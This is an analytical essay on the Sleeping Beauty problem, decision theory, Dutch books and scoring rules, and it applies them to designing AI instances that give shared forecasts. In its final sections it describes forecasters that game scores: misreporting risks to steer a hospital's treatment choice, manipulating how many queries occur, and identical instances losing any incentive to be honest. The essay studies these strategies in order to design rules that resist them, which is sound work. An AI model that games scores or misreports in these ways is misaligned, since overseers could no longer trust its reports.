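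CDT with double halving never counts the second instance. It values a bet that wins 6 or loses 10 at −2 and rejects it, even though always accepting gains 1 on average. EDT with thirding counts the second instance twice. It correctly accepts that bet, but it also accepts one that wins 4 or loses 10, which it values at 2 even though always accepting loses 1 on average.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes this from the point of view of a thirder who uses CDT. Such a thirder thinks that EDT wrongly counts the effects of one action several times, and that halving gives too little weight to worlds with several indistinguishable wakings. In the standard problem, these two mistakes cancel exactly.

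CDT with thirding also agrees with ex ante value in a whole class of problems, which Conitzer (2015) calls additive games in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* In these games, Beauty's actions change neither how often she wakes nor what she knows at later wakings, and the effect of each action on the payoff doesn't depend on her other actions. Ex ante value is then a sum over decision points, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. A thirder's beliefs are proportional to these probabilities, so she maximises the same sum. A halfer divides the weight of a run among its wakings, so she gives too little weight to runs with many wakings.

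Drawing one instance at random and settling only its bet also makes the coin case additive, because each acceptance on tails then adds 3 on average. An instance using CDT with thirding values acceptance at ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 10, or about −1.33, and rightly declines. With the same beliefs, it would wrongly accept if it overlooked the draw and used 6 instead of 3, so it also needs to know the payment rule.

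### Why CDT needs thirding

When payoffs depend on how the instances' actions combine, ex ante value can no longer be split into a separate part for each action. CDT with thirding is still related to the slope of ex ante value, which is the rate at which that value changes as the instances become more likely to choose a given action.

Suppose the designer raises the probability of an action a in information set I by a tiny amount. Ex ante value V is a sum of payoffs, each multiplied by the probabilities along its path, so the product rule of calculus gives one term for every decision point h in I. That term is the probability of reaching h, times U(h, a), the expected payoff of taking a at h and following the policy everywhere else. The slope of V in the probability of a is therefore

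Σ P(h) · U(h, a) = N(I) · Σ [P(h)/N(I)] · U(h, a).

The fractions in square brackets are the probabilities that thirding assigns. CDT evaluates an action by U(h, a), where the action changes at one point and all others stay fixed. The slope of ex ante value therefore equals the expected number of visits times the value that CDT with thirding gives to the action.

Raising the probability of one action lowers that of another, so improving a policy requires comparing how fast its value V changes with each probability. In the coin case under the all-accept rule, V = 3p² − 5p, where p is the probability that an instance accepts. An instance that uses CDT with thirding assigns probability 1/3 to heads, where accepting loses 10, and 2/3 to tails, where accepting wins 6 if the other instance also accepts. Accepting is therefore worth (2/3)(6p) − (1/3)(10) = 4p − 10/3, and declining is worth 0. Multiplying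 4p − 10/3 by the expected number of visits, 3/2, gives 6p − 5, which is the slope of V.

The same identity explains why Aumann and colleagues' driver has no reason to deviate from the best plan. His weighted totals for continuing and exiting differ by 4 − 6q, the slope he would have calculated at the bar.

An instance can safely hold its twin fixed when evaluating a small change in its own behavior, even though the twin will make the same change. If two instances each become slightly more likely to accept, the effect on the payoff is close to the sum of their separate effects. The difference comes from both changing at once, and it shrinks with the square of the change. For large changes, the difference can matter a great deal.

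In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz works through all four pairings of belief and decision rule for the driver and finds that they lead to different solutions. He notes that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who ended at 4/9, implicitly uses EDT but wrongly keeps his belief fixed while he varies his policy. With that corrected, EDT with thirding yields about 0.53, the answer Milano and Perea defend. The driver who combined CDT with divided weights wanted to continue more often than the best plan prescribes.

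### From equilibria to the best policy

Under CDT with thirding, a policy is an equilibrium if no single change of action looks better at any information set that the policy reaches. Under EDT with double halving, the instance compares all the action probabilities it could use at its information set, assuming that every decision point in that set will use the same ones and keeping the policy at other information sets fixed.

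EDT with double halving adds up the payoffs of all runs through I, each weighted by P(z)/R(I). The agent's choice at I cannot change whether a run reaches I at all, so R(I) is constant. The choice also doesn't affect the payoffs of runs that avoid I. The instance therefore picks the action probabilities that maximise ex ante value with the rest of the policy held fixed.

Every policy that is best ex ante is an equilibrium under EDT with double halving, because no change at a single information set can improve it. Every equilibrium under EDT with double halving is also an equilibrium under CDT with thirding. This follows from the slope identity, because V cannot slope upwards in any direction open to the instance when the probabilities at an information set are already the best ones available there. Tewolde and colleagues credit the result to 2022 work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on choice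 in games of imperfect recall, with a forerunner in Piccione and Rubinstein.

But CDT with thirding may also have no reason to depart from a bad policy. Under the all-accept rule, it values acceptance at 4p − 10/3, which gives three equilibria. At p = 0, acceptance has negative value, so the instances decline. At p = 5/6, they are indifferent. At p = 1, each instance expects its twin to accept, so it expects to win 6 on tails and values its own acceptance at 2/3. The ex ante values of the three policies are 0, about −2.08 and −2. The middle one is the worst policy available, because the ex ante value, 3p² − 5p, is lowest at p = 5/6.

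Under EDT with double halving, p = 0 is the only equilibrium. The instance compares whole policies and sees that if both instances always accept, they lose 2 on average. The coin case has only one information set, so an equilibrium of this kind is a policy that is best ex ante. An instance that combined EDT with thirding would value always accepting at ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 10 = 2/3 and choose it.

EDT with double halving can also fall short when there are several information sets. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two. At the first, the player chooses left, centre or right, and going left brings her back to the same choice without her noticing. At the second, she chooses X or Y. She earns 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X, and 1 for going right at once and then choosing Y. All other paths earn nothing. If she chooses left, right, X and Y with probabilities l, r, x and y, her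 ex ante value is 5lrx + ry.

Always choosing right and then Y earns 1. If she plans to choose Y, going right is best, and if she always goes right at once, choosing Y is best, so she can't do better by changing her policy at only one information set. But if she changes both, mixing left and right equally and then choosing X, she earns 5 × ½ × ½ = 5/4. The information sets are in effect like members of a team, who can get stuck in an arrangement that none of them can improve alone.

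CDT with thirding can do even worse in the same tree. If the player plans to choose centre and then X, she earns nothing. CDT with thirding allows this plan because switching to left or right at a single visit also earns nothing. Under EDT with double halving, she would reject the plan because she would compare it with an equal mix of left and right at every visit.

CDT with thirding has an advantage in games with several players because an equilibrium always exists. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove this in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, which extends to such games the approach in which a player controls only her present action. In their example, a policeman chasing a forgetful driver waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway. A camera always catches her if she takes the second exit. If she continues with probability p at each exit and he waits at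 the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any fixed q, either always continuing or always exiting beats every mixture of the two, so a driver who compares whole policies will choose one of them. The policeman anticipates her choice and catches her, which gives her a reason to switch, so no pair of policies is stable. If she instead judges one exit at a time, she and the policeman settle at p of about 0.62 and q of about 0.45, and she escapes 38% of the time. She would escape that same policeman 55% of the time by always taking the first exit, so her policy is stable only because she doesn't consider changing it as a whole.

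### Bets that lose either way

Much of the debate about Beauty's beliefs concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they lose money whatever happens. If a belief leads Beauty to accept such a set, that seems to count against the belief.

Hitchcock published the best-known example in 2004, and Conitzer describes it. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty an even bet of 15 on tails. At each waking, he offers her an even bet of 10 on heads. A halfer who uses CDT considers all of these bets fair, and a small bonus would make her want to accept them. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall in either case.

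Arntzenius, and later Draper and Pust, pointed out that a halfer who uses EDT avoids the Dutch book. At a waking, she assumes that on tails she takes the bet on both days, so its value to her is ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, and she declines. In 2010, Briggs proved that thirders who use CDT and halfers who use EDT are both immune to Dutch books in problems of this kind. Thirders who use EDT are not immune. In the coin case, for example, such a thirder takes an even bet of 9 on heads beforehand and then, at each decision point, a bet that wins 4 on tails and loses 10 on heads. On heads she wins 9 and loses 10, and on tails she loses 9 and wins 4 twice, so she loses 1 overall either way.

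Hitchcock's Dutch book therefore refutes halving only for someone who accepts CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer on these grounds and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. The dispute then becomes one about decision theory rather than beliefs.

A Dutch book is convincing only if the bookie knows no more than Beauty does. Suppose he sells her an even-odds bet of 15 on heads on Sunday, and on Monday a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 20 on heads. A thirder accepts both and loses 5 however the coin lands. But this sure loss depends on the bookie knowing that it is Monday. If he slept and forgot as Beauty does, he would sell her the second bet twice on tails, and she would gain 5 in that case. And if she knew that he offers it only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer, so her probability for tails would fall to 1/2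 and she would refuse.

Draper and Pust showed that Lewis's version of halving fails even under fair conditions. Suppose Beauty accepts an even bet of 15 on tails on Sunday. After hearing that it is Monday, she puts heads at 2/3 and accepts a bet that wins 12 on heads and loses 18 on tails. She loses 3 overall whichever way the coin lands, even though everyone involved knew what day it was. Double halfers avoid this loss because they stay at 1/2 and so reject the second bet.

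### When the decisions are alike but not identical

Conitzer then constructs a book against EDT itself. Beauty now always wakes twice, in coloured rooms. One coin toss makes Monday's room white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, the bookie offers a bet that wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 if it is the opposite colour. In every white or black room, he offers a bet that wins 9 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour and loses 24 if it is grey.

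In a white room, halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3, because it is true in two of the three remaining possible worlds and each world contains just one white room. Someone who uses CDT values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and declines. Someone who uses EDT may reason that black and white rooms present the same problem, so if she accepts here, she also accepts in the black room. She would then win twice on "opposite", which makes the bet worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4. She therefore accepts, and loses 2 across the two bets whichever side comes up.

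She mistakenly counts the gains from the black-room bets but not their losses. Being in a white room rules out the run with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, the only run in which accepting in a black room costs her money. Halving doesn't cancel this error because it doesn't reduce the weight of "opposite" here.

EDT as Tewolde and colleagues define it avoids this Dutch book because changing the policy at one information set leaves it unchanged at all others. Conitzer finds this restriction unappealing. If we see Kim treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to treat people on her right kindly too. Similarly, a choice in a white room is normally evidence about the choice in a black one. He adds that the problem doesn't depend on forgetting. Two Beauties who wake in separate rooms, share a bank account and cannot communicate accept the same losing bets if each takes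 her own choice as evidence of the other's.

This objection is serious for anyone who takes EDT to be a general theory of what choices are evidence for, but less so for a designer, who can stipulate which decision points an instance should treat as varying together. A designer who does this has adopted a computational rule that finds good policies, and can no longer defend the rule by saying that it follows the evidence.

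Abramowitz objects that in the usual betting arguments, Beauty maximises the expected value of her bets and ignores what share of her wealth she risks. If she can stake any share of her wealth at even odds at each waking, maximising expected value means staking everything each time, and repeated experiments will eventually bankrupt her. Abramowitz has her maximise the long-run growth of her wealth instead. If she stakes a share b on tails at every waking, one heads and one tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is highest at b = 1/3. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, recommends the same share at even odds to someone who thinks the chance of winning is 2/3. Abramowitz concludes that she is a thirder.

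His formula for the stake is sound, but the belief doesn't follow from it alone. The Kelly criterion treats each bet separately, as CDT does. A halfer who uses EDT would put tails at 1/2, assume that she stakes the same share on both days, and get (1 − b)(1 + b)², which also gives a stake of 1/3. Growth rates add up over successive bets, so the example works like an additive game, and the same two pairings give the right stake.

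### Strange beliefs with sensible bets

Even if both pairings choose well, one may have more credible beliefs than the other. Conitzer (2015) argues in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that double halving, which Briggs had named the Halfer Rule, does badly by that standard.

In his example, the experimenters toss two fair coins and always wake Beauty on both days. They show her how coin one fell on Monday and how coin two fell on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins apart. Suppose she sees heads. It seems obvious that the probability that the coins match is 1/2, since they are fair and independent. But a double halver only rules out the world with two tails. The other three worlds remain equally likely, and the coins match in just one of them, so the probability is 1/3. Thirding gives 1/2, because two of the four possible wakings in which she sees heads are in the world with two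 heads.

If she had seen tails, double halving would also have led her to 1/3. So on Sunday she puts the probability of a match at 1/2, though she is certain she will put it at 1/3 on both of the following days. This violates the Reflection Principle, which requires anyone who knows what she will believe tomorrow to believe it today. Halfers have long used that principle against thirders, who know on Sunday that they will put heads at 1/3 on Monday. If the experimenters later tell Beauty the day, double halving raises her probability of a match from 1/3 to 1/2. She could foresee this change too, and she loses no memory in between.

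Halfers can repair the rule by treating the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world, which restores 1/2 in the example. But suppose the experimenters let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin shows tails. The repaired rule then gives 1/3 when she sees heads. Under this rule, what she should believe on a heads day depends on whether the experimenters wake her on tails days, even though she can always tell the two kinds of day apart. A thirder's answer is 1/2 in both versions.

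Conitzer's example is a strong reason to doubt double halving as an account of belief, but it doesn't show that double halving leads to bad decisions. Suppose that whenever Beauty sees heads, someone offers her an even bet of 1 that the coins match. A double halfer who uses EDT expects to win twice if both coins show heads, so she values the bet at ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0. The bet is also fair ex ante, so the 1/3 gives the correct value when used as a weight, even if nobody would accept it as a probability.

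### Odds without beliefs

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, drops the beliefs altogether and derives Beauty's bets from the ordinary probability of the coin, the fact that her copies decide alike, and what the copies value. At each waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks for the highest price x she should pay.

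If all profits go to one common cause, buying earns 1 − x twice on tails and loses x once on heads. The expected profit is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to £2/3. The same holds if each copy cares about the total welfare of all copies. If the copies care about their average welfare, the two purchases on tails count as one, the expected value is ½ − x, and the limit drops to £1/2. A thirder who uses CDT would also pay up to £2/3, while the £1/2 limit looks like halving.

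These values correspond to payment rules in the coin case. Caring about the total has the same effect as paying for every acceptance, and caring about the average has the same effect as settling the bet of one randomly chosen instance. At a price of £2/3, the coupon either wins £1/3 or loses £2/3, which is the ratio of 1/2 from the table above. A price of £1/2 gives a ratio of 1.

Selfish copies are harder to treat because it is unclear whom a selfish copy should count as itself. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist on tails, but only one exists on heads. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about the agent with her own body, she ignores the loss when only Snow White exists. Her expected value is then −¼x + ½(1 − x), so she pays up to £2/3. If she instead cares about whoever is psychologically identical to her on heads, she counts a loss of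 x whichever agent exists, so she pays only up to £1/2.

An average also depends on who is included. If Beauty averages over her copies and one outsider, her limit rises from £1/2 to £4/7, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. Halfers face a similar difficulty when they must choose which class of observers their own waking is a random draw from.

Armstrong needs principles to derive the choices of a copy that is already awake from these plans. The main one is that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. Another is that how a problem came about makes no difference, so copies without a common past should choose as if they had one. For selfish copies, he adds that two situations require the same decision if they have the same possible joint decisions and payoffs. He concedes that a defender of CDT could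 object to this last one because it assumes that the copies' decisions are correlated.

This approach leaves out little that matters to a designer who knows what the instances are supposed to achieve, but it gives Beauty no probability for heads. Armstrong accepts this and thinks probability is the wrong tool for such cases. In his view, the Dutch book arguments for thirding rely on an unstated assumption about how much each copy values the others.

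### Can payoffs settle a belief?

A policy can produce good results even if the beliefs behind it are false. A gambler who thinks that red comes up two times in three at roulette may bet on red and win, but winning doesn't show that he was right.

In 2013, James Shaw used the payoffs of a game, which Conitzer examines, to argue against thirding. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and each time she presses Left or Right. On heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On tails, she gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If her presses differ, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right on Monday. Shaw has her assume that she presses the same button at all her other wakings. A thirder who uses CDT then expects $20 more from pressing Right, whichever button she presses at the others. So she always presses Right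 and gets $200, although always pressing Left would have earned her $250 on average.

Conitzer answers with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she makes the same choice on the other two awakenings, whichever it is, pressing Right now gains her $100. So if she uses CDT, she always presses Right and ends with $100, when she could have had $200 by never pressing it. Halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about without a coin, so her beliefs can't explain the loss.

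He then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, Beauty plays the same game, and on tails she gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she mistakenly believes that tails has a probability of 99%, she presses Left and earns more than she would with the correct belief.

Both games are cases of the trap in the all-accept rule, where a poor policy is stable under CDT with thirding. The best policy is also stable, but it requires Beauty to randomise, which Shaw forbids. In the three-waking game, pressing Right with a probability of about 15% earns about $221, and in Shaw's game a probability of about 9% earns $252. Shaw's game therefore shows a weakness of CDT when actions have to be coordinated, and it gives no reason to prefer 1/2 to 1/3.

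Additive games don't have this weakness. In them, a thirder who uses CDT always does best, while a halfer who uses CDT sometimes doesn't. Conitzer takes this as some support for thirding, but not as conclusive. A halfer can use EDT instead, or she can say that once she is awake, she should maximise her payoff by her present beliefs, even if the plan as a whole does worse. The second reply is available to a person who judges her life from her present position, but it is of little use to a designer who has to accept the combined results of all the instances.

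Others hold that in such cases the odds at which Beauty should bet may differ from what she believes. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* attributes this view to Bradley and Leitgeb and rejects it, but argues that a halfer who falls for a Dutch book need not be irrational.

Conitzer also considers a Beauty who receives chocolate right after each choice and cares only about the present moment. She doesn't care what she does at other wakings, so her choices should reveal her beliefs directly. But he doubts that such a restricted case adds much to the original question. In the standard betting problem, a thirder who uses CDT and a halfer who uses EDT accept the same bets, so nobody can tell from the bets alone what either of them believes. One would have to ask them for a probability and judge its accuracy.

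## How should a forecast given by every instance be scored?

Asking an agent for a probability reveals its belief only if the agent has a reason to answer honestly. A proper scoring rule gives a single forecaster that reason, because the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. When several instances give the same forecast, the best report can also depend on how their scores are combined.

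### A single forecaster

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports r, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which remains even after an honest report because the outcome is uncertain. The other term, (r − q)², is zero only if r equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

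The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The expected penalty has slope −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is also zero only at r = q. The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as r approaches 0.

Some natural scores don't reward honesty. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the truth. A weather forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.8 then expects a penalty of 0.32 for saying so, but only 0.2 for saying that rain is certain. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, reject this linear score for that reason and use the Brier score, which squares the difference.

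### One waking or two

If someone gives two forecasts whatever the outcome, the same report is best whether we add the penalties or average them. The choice between adding and averaging matters when the number of forecasts depends on the outcome. For example, Sleeping Beauty gives one forecast on heads and two on tails. She can't tell her wakings apart, so she reports the same probability r for heads each time.

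If Beauty adds up the penalties, her expected total is

½(1 − r)² + ½ × 2r².

The expected total penalty is lowest at r = 1/3, where it is 1/3. Reporting 1/2 would give 3/8. If Beauty averages the penalties within each run instead, the two on tails count as one, and the expected penalty is ½(1 − r)² + ½r². The best report is then 1/2, with an expected penalty of 1/4, compared with 5/18 for reporting 1/3. Kierland and Monton conclude that thirders and halfers may have different goals.

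The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. Let s(heads) and s(tails) be the penalties that any strictly proper rule, one for which only the honest report is best, assigns to the report r. The expected total is

½ s(heads) + s(tails) = 3/2 × [⅓ s(heads) + ⅔ s(tails)].

The expression in brackets is a single forecaster's expected score if heads has a probability of 1/3, so the best report is 1/3. Averaging the instances' scores gives ½ s(heads) + ½ s(tails), for which the best report is 1/2.

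### Nine instances or one

Suppose a nightly software update fails half the time. When it fails, nine monitoring instances are each asked how likely it is that tonight's update has failed. When it succeeds, only one instance is asked. No instance knows how many others there are.

If Brier penalties are summed, a report of r has an expected penalty of ½ × 9(1 − r)² + ½r². This is lowest at r = 0.9, where it is 0.45, compared with 1.25 at r = 0.5. If the penalties are instead averaged within each night, the best report is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.41 for a report of 0.9.

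Both reports are correct about the update. In 100 nights, about 50 updates fail and produce 450 queries, and the 50 that succeed produce 50 queries. So 90% of queries follow a failed update, although the update fails on only 50% of nights. A technician who makes a separate decision about each machine that sends a query, with separate costs, needs 0.9. A manager who makes one decision per night, such as whether to keep an engineer on call, needs 0.5, because acting on 0.9 would count each failure nine times.

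Anyone who knows how many queries each outcome produces can convert one answer into the other. A report of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on failure, and dividing by the nine queries that a failure produces gives even odds. The nine reports shouldn't count as independent pieces of evidence, since the instances all had the same information. A manager who receives nine reports already knows from their number that the update has failed.

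Averaging is ambiguous when there are several nights. One can average the penalties within each night and then across nights, which keeps the best report at 0.5, or pool the reports from all nights and average their penalties. With pooling over two nights, both updates fail with probability 1/4, and then every report concerns a failure. Only one fails with probability 1/2, and then nine of the ten reports concern a failure. The best report is therefore ¼ + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7. As the number of nights grows, the share of reports that concern a failure approaches 0.9, and so does the best report.

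| How the penalties are combined | Best report for heads (Sleeping Beauty) | Best report for a failed update |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all penalties | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Average within each run | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Average over the pool from two runs | 5/12 | 0.7 |
| Average over the pool from ten runs | about 0.35 | about 0.88 |

A developer who ranks forecasting systems by their average penalty over a long log is therefore close to summing the penalties, even if she didn't intend to. With a short log, the best report depends on how many nights the log covers, even though each night's update is unrelated to the others.

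### Scores are bets too

A score rewards accuracy, so instances may treat a report as they treat a bet. When penalties are summed across instances, an instance that uses CDT with thirding assigns failure a probability of 0.9 and reports it. An instance that uses EDT with double halving assigns failure a probability of 0.5 but also reports 0.9, because it expects nine penalties if the update has failed and one if it hasn't. An instance that uses EDT with thirding counts the nine instances in both the probability and the penalties, so it reports about 0.99. One that uses CDT with double halving counts them in neither and reports 0.5.

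An instance that uses CDT and thirding will report 0.5 if it knows the penalties are averaged, even though it believes 0.9, because its own report makes up only a ninth of the average when the update has failed. So a scoring rule that is proper for each single forecast doesn't guarantee honest reports once the scores are combined.

### The dispute over total and average accuracy

Philosophers have used accuracy to argue about what Beauty should believe, apart from any reward. Kierland and Monton suggest that she has reason to minimise total inaccuracy if she wants all her opinions to be accurate, including those she holds at other wakings. If she cares only about her present opinion, she has reason to minimise average inaccuracy, because she doesn't know which waking this is and the average is her best estimate of how inaccurate that opinion is. A thirder can challenge that estimate, because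 she thinks she is twice as likely to be in a tails run as in a heads run. With those weights, the best report is 1/3 even if only the present opinion matters.

They hold that both goals are permissible when one person wakes twice, but they favour averaging when the second waking belongs to a duplicate, because Beauty, as a seeker of truth, needn't care whether other people are accurate. They also object that a thirder who counts duplicates should become almost certain that the world keeps splitting into copies, if she gives that idea any chance at all. The first reason has little weight for an operator who has to answer for every instance's output.

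Kim argued in *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* (2022) that halving fails even if the goal is the best average. Kim considers the chances the coin could have at present. Heads has a chance of 1/2 if it is Monday and the toss is still to come, and tails is certain if Beauty is awake on Tuesday. One set of credences dominates another if its expected inaccuracy is lower in both cases.

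Suppose a halfer gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. If her penalty is the sum of the squared errors for these three possibilities, its expected value is 0.625 on Monday and 0.875 on Tuesday. Credences of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, in the same order, lower the expected penalty on both days, to about 0.594 and 0.844. According to Kim, no other credences dominate the thirder's in this way, and the only halfers who avoid being dominated are those who are certain that it is Monday.

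This argument fails if the question is only about the coin. On Monday, 1/2 is the best report for heads, so any other report scores worse on that day and can't dominate it. The halfer in the example loses because of how she combines the coin with the day. Given that it is Monday, she considers heads twice as likely as tails, although the coin is fair.

Kim also finds that standard halvers and thirders each expect some other set of credences to have higher total accuracy than their own. For example, a thirder who gives tails a weight of 2/3 and then adds up both of its wakings will expect a report of 1/5 for heads to score better than her own 1/3. The same double counting makes EDT with thirding accept bad bets.

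### Accuracy as seen from Sunday

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends halving by asking which way of updating Beauty should prefer on Sunday. If the coin lands tails, she will hold the updated belief twice, on Monday and on Tuesday. Schwarz averages the accuracy of the two and weights heads and tails by their Sunday probabilities. The waking on heads therefore has a weight of 1/2 and the two on tails have 1/4 each, so when she wakes she should assign a probability of 1/2 to heads and 3/4 to Monday. If she then learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to 2/3, as Lewis held.

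He argues against adding up accuracy across instances by imagining Fred, whose home planet, Sunday, has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy Fred's body and recreate it on Monday. If a coin lands tails, the machine will also create a second copy on Tuesday. If Fred maximises total accuracy, he should plan to wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails. He would then know tonight that he will disagree with himself tomorrow, even though he expects to learn nothing relevant.

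Schwarz also points out that a total score depends on the number of believers. If accuracy earns positive scores, splitting into many people with poor beliefs can be better than remaining one person with excellent beliefs. If scores are negative, remaining one person with poor beliefs can be better than becoming many with excellent ones. This matters if instances can influence how many of them will receive a question, because they gain by preventing queries when penalties are summed and by causing more when positive scores are summed.

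He concedes that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. Heads and tails combine with Monday and Tuesday in four equally likely ways, and being awake rules out one of the two with heads. But he denies that a rational belief depends only on present evidence. Beauty also has to preserve her Sunday beliefs, and because she may lose her memory, she needs a policy that limits the damage.

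Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies that this average depends on details that should make no difference. In Schwarz's version of the story, the experimenters erase Beauty's memory on Monday night only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version, they erase it either way. If the coin lands heads, Beauty then also wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing after Sunday, and her Wednesday belief enters the average. The weight of the Monday waking on heads falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as each of the two wakings on tails, and the best credence in heads becomes 1/3. In Elga's version, the experimenters erase her memory after every waking, and the best credence is 3/7. Yet Beauty always knows when it is Wednesday, so what happens then should not affect her belief on Monday.

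The problem is clearer if tails leads to a million wakings and Beauty learns the date at once on all but the first two. Her perfectly accurate beliefs on the other 999,998 days make up almost all of the average, so her mistakes on Monday and Tuesday hardly affect it. Under the rule, she should then be about 99.9998% sure of heads when she doesn't know the date.

The same thing can happen in the log of a forecasting system. Suppose that after each failed update, ninety more instances receive the question with an error message that reveals the answer. They report 1 and incur no penalty. If the developer averages the penalties over all 99 reports from that night, the nine uninformed instances make up only an eleventh of the average, and their best report drops from 0.5 to 1/12. If the developer sums the penalties instead, their best report stays at 0.9.

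Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all these versions. But suppose the experimenters tell her a little later that it is Monday, and on Sunday she also cares how accurate her belief will be then. If she must derive that belief from her waking one by ordinary conditioning, the best compromise under the Brier score is a credence in heads of about 0.42 on waking. Maximizing total accuracy gives 1/3 whether or not the later belief is counted.

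A designer can avoid this drift by fixing one report for instances that don't know the day and another for instances that do, since the two groups are in different information sets. With the repaired average, both reports are 1/2, which is double halving. The compromise of 0.42 arises only for a believer whose later credence has to follow from her earlier one.

Ackermans also argues against Lewis without using a score. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, whether or not the experimenters then wake her. In the dream she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, and for all she knows it is Tuesday. When they do wake her, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so her probability for heads must fall below 1/2. If the four combinations of coin result and day were equally likely in the dream, it falls to 1/3. Defenders of Lewis can reply that a Beauty who dreams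 is in a different situation, but they must then explain why a dream containing no information about the coin should change what she believes afterwards.

### Forecasts that steer a decision

In all these cases, the event doesn't depend on the forecast. But people often ask for a forecast to decide what to do, and the forecaster may then gain by influencing the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster who wants the best score will predict exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and will probably die, which makes the prediction fairly accurate. Any higher prediction would be far off, because the hospital would then provide extra care and save most such patients.

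A forecaster can still gain by giving a false forecast if the hospital asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, chooses the option with the lower risk, and scores only the forecast for that option. Suppose the true risks are 20% with extra care and 90% without. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care raises the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it, and the honest forecast of 90% has an expected penalty of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster reliably reveal the best option.

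Hudson avoids this by having two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters who report r and t, and a true risk of q under the chosen option, the expected penalty of the first becomes

[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(t − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (r − q)² − (t − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which made the less uncertain option attractive, cancels. If the other forecaster is honest, the best possible result is 0 under either option, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the hospital toward one of them.

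The two forecasters also can't safely tell the same lie. Suppose both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, and the hospital bases its choice on the most favourable forecast it receives for each option. Both have a joint penalty of 0. But if one of them switches to the honest 20%, the hospital provides the care, and that forecaster's penalty is 0 − (0.95 − 0.2)², or about −0.56. Hudson proves that with this decision rule, if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker always chooses the best option in equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this zero-sum form can achieve this.

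### When the competitors are identical

The proof relies on each forecaster changing its report while the others keep theirs. Hudson calls the assumption that forecasters have equal information a gap in the theory, but a less worrying one when one model supplies all the forecasts. Identical instances do have equal information, but they can't change their reports separately. The paper doesn't discuss the difficulty this raises, so the following argument is an inference from its formula.

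If two instances always give the same report, r equals t, and both have a joint penalty of 0 whether they are honest or not. Randomising doesn't help, because two instances with the same policy have the same expected penalty, so the difference is still 0. Every policy therefore has the same ex ante value. An instance that uses EDT loses both its incentive to steer the hospital and its incentive to be honest. An instance that uses CDT holds its twin's report fixed, so it still has a reason to correct a shared lie.

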